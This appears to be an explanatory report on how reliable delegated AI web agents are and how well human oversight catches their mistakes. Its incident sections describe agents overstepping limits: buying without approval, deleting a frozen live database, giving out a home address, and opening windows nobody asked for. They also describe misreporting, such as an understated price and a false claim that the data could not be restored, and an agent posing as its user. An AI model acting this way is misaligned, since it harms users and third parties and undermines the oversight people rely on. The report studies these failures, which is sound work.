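In the partly completed runs, the agent finished 68% of the necessary steps on average. Its success rate ranged from 35% in OneNote to 65% in Calculator.

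The paper's 95% interval for the success rate, 49.8% to 55.3%, is calculated as if every command were independent. But the commands came from only eight people and covered 304 different tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also encouraged participants to issue at least ten commands a day. Participants averaged about seven and a half, and may have issued some of those more for the study than for themselves.

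The result is close to the 57.6% that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than GPT-5 on OSWorld, but it completed only 48.5% of the participants' commands when Kodandaram and colleagues reran them. The OLLA harness may have lowered its score by making every model work through a program's visible controls, whereas Claude often writes code when it can. The study has no results for the leading models of late 2026.

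### What went wrong, and what participants wanted

Annotators could assign several errors to one run. The table covers GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful runs, but the counts for dropped requirements and stopping at the wrong time include only those that were partly completed.

| Error | Runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on a control that didn't exist or was somewhere else | 147 |
| Missing an option hidden behind a menu or dialog | 128 |
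| Following a familiar procedure that didn't fit the program | 102 |
| Dropping one of the user's requirements | 89 |
| Stopping too early, or not stopping | 76 |
| Choosing a common default instead of the requested setting | 68 |
| Losing track of an earlier window or tab | 61 |
| Failing to carry work from one program to another | 44 |
| Getting a formula, range or order wrong | 35 |

In one run, the agent couldn't find Word's custom margin setting and reported that it didn't exist. In another, a participant asked it to save a file as a PDF. It selected the right format but never clicked the final Save button. A sighted user could see that the dialog was still open. A blind user has to trust the agent's report or check with a screen reader, which is the work she had hoped to avoid. An agent booking the traveller's ticket might likewise stop before the final confirmation.

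The agent did best when a command, such as changing a font or inserting a table, matched a control that was easy to find. Participants therefore got several hundred small jobs done. But the researchers didn't compare the agent with the participants' usual way of working, so the study can't show whether the agent saved them effort overall.

In interviews, participants described uses that don't require the agent to finish a task. They wanted it to explain a chart or an unfamiliar menu, tell them what had changed after an action, or teach them the steps so they could do the task alone next time. One wanted it to ask "before clicking something important".

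Some participants never tried the agent on banking, passwords or personal documents. Some also gave up on kinds of task that had failed repeatedly, which makes the success rate look better. Suppose half of a person's commands are easy and succeed 90% of the time, and half are hard and succeed 30% of the time. Her overall success rate is 60%, but if she stops giving the hard commands, it rises to 90% even though the agent hasn't improved. A developer's success figures from ordinary use would have the same bias.

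*AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) describes a study in which 30 blind and low-vision people completed tasks more successfully with a conversational browsing prototype than with screen readers. It also covers a test by AudioEye in which agents made 1,560 attempts on six websites. On the least accessible site, completion rose from 31% to 96% after accessibility fixes. AudioEye sells accessibility services and so profits from that conclusion, but Elnaffar and Rashidi's comparison of two versions of an online shop suggests the same.

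### Little public data on what people delegate

Developers could answer many of these questions from their own records, but they have said little in public. When Google launched Auto Browse, a product director said, without giving numbers, that testers had used it to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

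Meta released Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on 22 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) cites a Guardian figure of 3 million downloads within about a week of the release. Downloads don't measure how many errands people give the agent. There appear to be no public figures for how often people interrupt Muse or Auto Browse partway through a task, or how many still use them after a month.

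Meta's employees tried Muse before its launch, and Reuters saw some of their internal posts. Paul reported that one employee found it so useful for arranging a three-week honeymoon that they called it "the third participant". Another described an agent that was asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, but got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Meta's chief technology officer kept having to log in again, sometimes several times within a few minutes. An employee who wanted Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly found it unreliable. Results varied widely, but employees testing an unreleased product aren't typical users.

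### Trials by reviewers

Journalists usually test an agent for a few days or weeks on tasks from their own lives. Their accounts can show how a failure unfolds and what it takes to catch it.

Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, used Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent, for a week in early 2025. In a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he reported that it booked a restaurant and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but got a date wrong on a calendar and failed to negotiate with a customer service agent. When he asked for a cheaper internet plan, Operator missed a minus sign and told him that a plan costing $13 a month less than his current one cost $13 a month. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and found in the small print that the price would later go up by $16. He checked before switching, so the mistake cost him nothing, and Operator's second answer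 may have saved him from a bad deal.

Reviewers were still unimpressed at the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren't Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) reports that, in a month of use, products including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet had occasional bugs and struggled with some seemingly simple requests. The Verge also tested several AI browsers and concluded that "stapling an AI assistant to a browser" doesn't transform how people use a chatbot, as quoted in Futurism's *Caught in a Web*.

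Opinions were more divided by autumn 2026. In the New York Times article *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent*, Tan (2026) described using Muse for dozens of tasks over two weeks, including ordering groceries and scheduling meetings. He called it the most useful AI app he had ever used. In one case, Muse phoned his dental insurer, gave his member number, answered a security question and waited on hold. It then transferred the call to Tan, and leaving the conversation to him limited the damage it could do.

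Foster (2026) read the same article and, in *Meta's New A.I. Agent For Losers*, called the experience it described "extremely mediocre". They disagree about how much the help was worth, which a success rate wouldn't settle.

The choice of tasks also affects the verdict. PYMNTS, a payments news site, tried Muse on three basic consumer tasks and put its conclusion in the title, *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help*. Having to help may bother a user who expects to approve the payment anyway less than one who wants to hand over the whole order.

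Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data, also tested agents. Hale (2026) reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that the agents claimed more than they could do. Decodo has a commercial interest in how well agents browse without such tools, so its test deserves less weight than an independent one. However, StressWeb also found that agents claimed success too often.

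The longest of these trials went well apart from one lapse. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct, a personal agent that takes requests through messaging apps. It tracked flight prices, contacted airlines about missing points, collected insurance quotes and helped him build an interactive wedding invitation. But it also sent an email he hadn't finished writing.

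### Six incidents

The incidents below include Bhatia's email. Three happened mainly on live websites, and one of those was on a site owned by the agent's developer.

| Agent and date | What it did | Setting | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, February 2025 | Bought eggs without approval | Open web | The user, who paid $31.43 |
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Deleted a company's live database | Software project | The user, who had to restore it |
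| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Opened browser windows nobody had asked for | The user's own computer | Nobody |
| Muse, September 2026 | Sold a keyboard and gave out the seller's address | Meta's own marketplace | The buyer and the seller |
| Instinct, autumn 2026 | Sent an unfinished email | Email | Nobody, as far as the user knows |
| Muse, October 2026 | Kept ten shop items reserved for hours | Open web | Other shoppers |

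### When the agent doesn't ask

Fowler had asked Operator only to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed his logins to search grocery sites, which also gave it access to his saved cards. It first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. He told Operator it could add more eggs there to check the final price, but it moved to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

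Operator then bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, service and bag fees, a priority charge and a tip brought the total to $31.43, the amount recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator reported a total of only $19.68. Fowler found out about the purchase from a phone alert sent by his card's app.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase. The company admitted the failure and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case wasn't the only one. Its later ChatGPT agent asks before buying anything or sending email, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Operator was supposed to ask before purchases too, so this policy alone doesn't show that the newer agent will always do so.

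Bhatia's email went wrong at the same point. He was using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's press representative, and it sent the reply before he had approved the final text. He has since told it to always ask for permission. A send button that only the user can press would be safer than another instruction to the model.

The third case is more complicated because the user had given some permission in advance. Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. When a buyer called Usman asked whether it was still available, Muse agreed a price and sent him Robb's address. Several hours later, Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. Usman left after about 20 minutes.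 An hour later, Muse apologised in Robb's name for being "tied up".

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb and Usman later made amends. Usman's family had still wasted part of an evening, and a stranger had Robb's address.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but said he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers. He had also left on a standing permission for Muse to reply to Marketplace messages, and expected it to ask him again before anyone visited, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating in late September, when it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Either the agent broke its limits or an experienced reviewer misunderstood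 what he had allowed, and neither possibility is reassuring.

Meta's executives worried that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones go ahead once the user has authorised them. Robb's case shows a weakness in sorting actions this way. Replying to a message sounds low-risk, but these replies contained a price, a home address and an appointment. An approval step based on the content of a message would have caught at least the address.

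In this case, Muse was working on its own developer's website and faced no hostile page or barrier against bots. It communicated well enough that Usman believed he was talking to Robb. CoworkerBench's agents likewise did the technical work well and then made promises that needed someone else's approval.

### When the agent is wrong about the damage

Replit sells a service that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, despite his freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

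The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. The news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described the feature he needed, which also reversed changes to databases. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

The case involved no websites, so it is limited evidence about browsing, but it suggests that users should check any agent's account of its own mistake. If the traveller's assistant cancels the wrong ticket and tells her that the fare is gone, she should check with the train company before buying another. For the same reason, Muse's later admission that it "never asked for consent", quoted in Bot Mutiny, is weak evidence of what happened inside the system, much weaker than the messages themselves.

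### When the agent goes further than expected

An agent can also cause trouble, or come close to it, by being resourceful. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar in a program he was writing and asking it to look for the cause. He left his computer for a few minutes and came back to find the agent opening windows in Firefox and then Safari, although he hadn't told it to use a browser.

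The agent had found its own way to take screenshots of browser windows. It had also edited the program's files to simulate a key press and set up a small local server to collect measurements. An automatic safeguard then switched the session to an older model, Claude Opus, which finished fixing the bug, and nothing broke.

Willison had given the agent broad access to his own computer. He could reconstruct its actions afterwards because he had the full record of the session and asked Opus to write a report on the techniques it had used. Someone who delegates a train booking probably wouldn't check the record or ask for a report, and might not understand what they found. On a live site, the same persistence could get an agent past an obstacle or take it somewhere the user never intended, as when the ClawBench agent gave up on Zillow and went to a different rental site.

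Sometimes an agent does what its user wants but causes problems for other people. The RealReal, a resale shop, lets shoppers reserve an item for 20 minutes. In an experiment by The Verge, Muse kept renewing its reservations on ten items for hours without buying any, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026). Many of the shop's goods are one of a kind, so nobody else could buy those items in the meantime. A person could do the same by hand, but few would have the patience. A test that measures only whether the agent completed its user's task would count this as a success.

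### The missing denominator

These incidents prove that an agent can pay without asking despite a rule against it, and can give a stranger its user's address. They also give a rough idea of how severe such failures can be. The actual losses were small, but the loss in the Replit case would have been serious without a working backup, and Robb's visitor could have been dangerous.

The reported incidents don't show how often such failures happen. Calculating a rate requires a count of failures and a count of uses, and neither is public. Suppose all 3 million people who downloaded Muse gave it one errand a week. If it took a serious unapproved action once in 10,000 errands, there would be 300 cases a week. If it did so once in a million, there would be three. A handful of news stories in the first month fits either rate, because most people who suffer a small loss don't tell a journalist, and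 some never notice it.

News coverage can also exaggerate the risk, because an agent that sends a stranger to someone's home makes a better story than one that correctly orders washing powder. Robb and Fowler both write about technology for a living, so they were more likely than most people to try a new agent and to publicise what went wrong.

Favourable reviews are equally weak evidence about rare failures. If a reviewer delegates 30 errands and none goes seriously wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 errands without a serious failure, assuming the errands are independent and typical of what people delegate. No reviewer can run that many, and the developer might change the model before a group of users could.

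Developers are in a better position to measure how often agents fail, because their systems record when an agent pays, sends a message or asks for approval. They could publish the number of disputed purchases per million, or the share of sent messages that users hadn't approved. They would also need to audit a random sample of errands, since users complain only about the failures they notice.

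## Does delegating web tasks invite avoidable problems?

Critics of web agents can set out their case as an argument with four premises:

1. Assistants fail at a material rate on web tasks.
2. Users can't tell in advance which runs will fail.
3. Some failures are costly or permanent.
4. The user could do the task herself, or use a narrower tool, at modest cost.

They conclude that people who let an assistant act for them across the web suffer harm that they could have avoided.

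### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Willison holds a strong version of the view that delegating web tasks invites avoidable problems when it comes to browser extensions, mainly because of prompt injection. Amazon has made a related case in court against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. It also submitted statements that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. But Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

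In reply, Perplexity compared its agent to a browser that fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout, according to the appeals court's opinion by Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The digital rights group EFF sided with Perplexity, arguing that users operate the tool. These arguments support a person's right to use an agent, whether or not the agent works well.

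Anthropic rejects part of the argument in practice. In August 2026, it stopped asking most individual subscribers to approve each action in Claude Code, its programming agent, and used an automated check by default instead. In October, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to extend this default to most Claude apps. The company acknowledges that the check "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

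### How well the premises hold up

Agents fail often enough for the first premise to hold, at least on live sites. In early 2026, the best model tested on ClawBench completed a third of the benchmark's everyday errands, and there appear to be no comparable figures for today's leading models. Defenders of delegation can reply that models improve quickly, and that the best one already completes 98% of WorkBench's simple office requests. Further progress may defeat the argument for many errands, but the prospect of it is a weak reason to hand over a rent payment today.

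The claim that users can't predict failures holds for one-off errands but less so for repeated ones, because failures cluster in particular tasks.

Many errands do little harm when they go wrong, which is the best reply to the premise about serious failures. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who had a web agent order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The worst outcome was a meal with one item missing. But a minor errand can lead to an expensive mistake if the agent has broad access. Fowler asked Operator only to find cheap eggs, but it used his saved card to buy some.

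Not every user can easily do the task herself. The traveller can change her own ticket in a few minutes, but a blind user may face a site that her screen reader can't handle, and she may have to ask another person or go without. For users like her, this is a strong reply to the claim that delegation invites avoidable problems, although they may also find it harder to check the agent's work. Doing an errand oneself can also cause harm, because people make mistakes too.

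Even if all four premises are true, they show only that delegation causes some avoidable harm, which is also true of driving to the shops. To show that delegation is a mistake, a critic also has to show that the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

### When delegation pays

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, a success is worth V to the user, and a failure that nobody catches costs her L. Delegation pays when

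pV > (1 − p)L

or, solving for p,

p > L / (V + L)

For a benefit of $10, the required success rate rises quickly with the possible loss:

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| $1 | 9% |
| $10 | 50% |
| $50 | 83% |
| $100 | 91% |
| $500 | 98% |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is good enough for the tasks in the first two rows but not for the others, so it can sensibly be used to suggest a restaurant but not to book a non-refundable flight.

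A check changes the result. If it costs k and catches a share c of failures, the expected result is

pV − (1 − p)(1 − c)L − k

With an 80% success rate and a possible loss of $500, delegating without a check has an expected result of minus $92 ($8 − $100). A $3 check that catches 95% of failures raises this to zero ($8 − $5 − $3), so the user still gains nothing on average. Even this result is optimistic, because the formula assumes that a caught failure costs nothing further and that the user never rejects good work.

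The calculation so far compares delegating an errand with leaving it undone. If the user would otherwise do it herself, her own success rate q matters too. Let S be the value of the time she saves by delegating, and D the difference to her between an errand that goes right and one that goes wrong. Delegation then pays when

q − p < S / D

If delegating an errand saves a user $10 worth of time and a mistake costs $500, the agent can be at most two percentage points less reliable than the user. A user who gets such errands right 97% of the time therefore needs an agent that gets them right at least 95% of the time. If a mistake costs only $20, the agent can be up to 50 percentage points less reliable. People make mistakes too, so the agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for errands where mistakes are expensive it must be almost as reliable as the user, which is still a high standard.

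### How many mistakes people catch

The 95% in the example is optimistic. In four experiments, people caught between 14% and 60% of an agent's mistakes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, ran the study closest to the traveller's situation. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished runs by Magentic-UI, a web agent using GPT-5. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could check the agent's log and screenshots and use a browser, and they took about four minutes per answer. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

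The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch errors. The only improvement was that they rejected two fewer correct answers. The new display also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, by more than a point on a seven-point scale. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to be wary of trusting a neat summary with green ticks.

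In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

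Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors and beginners caught 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. The catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain some of the increase. Likewise, a traveller who knows the railway's ticket rules should be better at spotting a wrong booking than someone who often uses agents.

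In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

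Participants may have actually wanted some of the actions they approved. Nearly nine in ten let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call many real travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of the unrequested actions. They also had no money or messages of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

The worst result comes from Anthropic, which paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate may be higher in ordinary work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic used the result to justify a feature it was launching.

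The table applies these rates to the errand with an 80% success rate, a $10 benefit, a $500 loss and a check that costs $3. The experiments measured different kinds of mistakes, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Check | Failures caught | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −$92 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | −$81 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | 39% | −$56 |
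| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' reviewers | 54% | −$41 |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 60% | −$35 |
| The assumed check | 95% | $0 |

A check that catches 54% of failures also only slightly widens the range of errands worth delegating. Without a check, an agent with an 80% success rate is worth using if a failure costs less than $40. This check raises that limit to only about $55.

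### Why people wave requests through

People seem to pay less attention as permission requests pile up. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, but most of those are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Code reviewers show a similar trend over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests habit more than justified trust.

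Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

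This habit can cancel out some of the gains from better models. If an agent fails 20% of the time and its user catches 60% of failures, 8% of errands end in an uncaught failure. If a better model fails 10% of the time, but its user relaxes and catches 20% of failures, the figure is still 8%. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

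Asking users for approval less often, but with more information each time, may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of requests for single actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether the user can reverse the action. That would tell her roughly how large L is, which she most needs to know when deciding how closely to check the request.

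Automated checks aren't subject to fatigue. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands its testers saw, and the testers caught only six that it missed. But a check for dangerous actions may not flag a ticket for a train that arrives at 1:20 when the traveller wanted to arrive before one o'clock, because the traveller did ask for a ticket.

Yan's experiment also shows the limits of adding a model to a human approval step. For one group, a model decided which actions needed the user's approval. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and cut the number of approval requests from 18 to 10, but participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

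### What safeguards cost and what they leave

Users can start supervising an agent before it acts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Setting limits in advance has an advantage over the other practices because it doesn't depend on the user paying attention when the agent makes a mistake.

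| Safeguard | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The user places the order or sends the message herself | She acts on a wrong answer |
| Drafts for approval | She has to read each draft closely | She overlooks an error, or the draft doesn't show it |
| Spending limit | She handles larger purchases herself | Wrong purchases below the limit, and harm that isn't financial |
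| Separate account | She sets it up and shares what the agent needs | Mistakes and leaks involving whatever she shared |
| List of permitted sites | The agent can't use a helpful site that she didn't foresee | Mistakes or hostile text on a permitted site |
| Undo | She has to notice the mistake in time, and may pay a fee | Sent messages, leaked data and sold-out trains |

Spending limits are unusually good value. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and each success is worth $10, a $40 limit lets the user break even on average without any check. A near-perfect check costing $3 gives the same result when the possible loss is $500. This comparison assumes that the user can lose only money. The limit also has to apply to total spending, because an agent that repeats a purchase could spend many times a per-purchase limit.

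Restricting where an agent can act also reduces the number of permission requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that running Claude Code inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut these requests by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. A professional developer may accept that work, but someone who wants help with a train ticket probably won't.

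Access limits don't stop an agent from doing too much within them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that respected every permission and still did more than anyone had asked. When refused, an agent may also look for another way to reach the same goal. A list of permitted sites would have kept the ClawBench agent from leaving Zillow for another rental site, but it wouldn't stop an agent from applying for the wrong flat on Zillow.

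Users may not set firm limits if the product leaves the choice to them. Yan asked a third group to write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two thirds of them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the people whose approval was needed for every action.

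Yan recruited some of the third group separately, and the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse. But it suggests that a strict default, such as a low spending limit that the user can raise, would protect people better than a settings page that makes it easy to postpone the decision.

### Assisting a person and replacing one

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it replaces a person than when it assists one. When an agent assists, a person reviews its work before it takes effect, so a bad suggestion is usually just annoying. They say this is why many people use coding assistants that are far from perfect. When an agent replaces the person, its output is the final action, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

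The distinction fits the break-even rule, since review lowers the share of failures that cause a loss. But how much it helps depends on how many failures the reviewer catches. If she catches 54% of the failures of an agent with a 90% success rate, 4.6% of errands still go wrong without her noticing. That rate is fine for shopping lists but too high for rent payments. An approval button therefore turns replacement into assistance only if the person also has the time, knowledge and information to say no.

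An agent's success rate doesn't clearly show how much review it needs, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The paper also cites a survey of 86 agent systems in real use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The organisations behind them evidently prefer short stretches of unattended work, and the traveller's errand takes two or three times as many steps.

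### Who bears the loss

When an agent makes a mistake, the loss can fall on the user, on a company or on a third party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case about a chatbot, it fell on the company. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to attend a funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

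Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay damages.

The ruling would help the traveller if the train company's chatbot misled her about the fee. If her assistant misreads a correct page and buys the wrong ticket, the train company has done nothing wrong, and the ruling doesn't settle whether she or the assistant's developer should pay.

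The Amazon case is more relevant to that question but doesn't settle it. After telling Perplexity to keep its agent out of the shop, Amazon sued the company in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. According to The Next Web's *Court lets Perplexity's AI agent shop on Amazon, overturning a ban*, Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. A district court temporarily barred the agent in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August.

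The appeals court's decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith therefore concluded that the user accesses the site, using the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

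The court didn't decide whether the user is also responsible for whatever the agent buys. Smith noted that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents, and he expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws, such as negligence law. The ruling was also preliminary and limited to the facts before the court.

Users often pay for an agent's mistakes first because the agent uses their card, as happened with Fowler's eggs. They may be able to return the goods or get a refund from the shop or the developer, but that takes time even when it works. Third parties are in a weaker position. The family that drove to collect Robb's keyboard, for example, had never agreed to deal with an agent.

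Sites can still try to keep agents out. The court said its decision didn't affect Amazon's ability to set terms of service for its customers, and it didn't order any site to admit agents. A user who sends an agent to a site that bars it may therefore break her agreement with the site, even if neither she nor the developer has broken anti-hacking law. Before delegating a purchase, she should check the site's terms as well as the agent's spending limit, particularly if she would mind losing her account.
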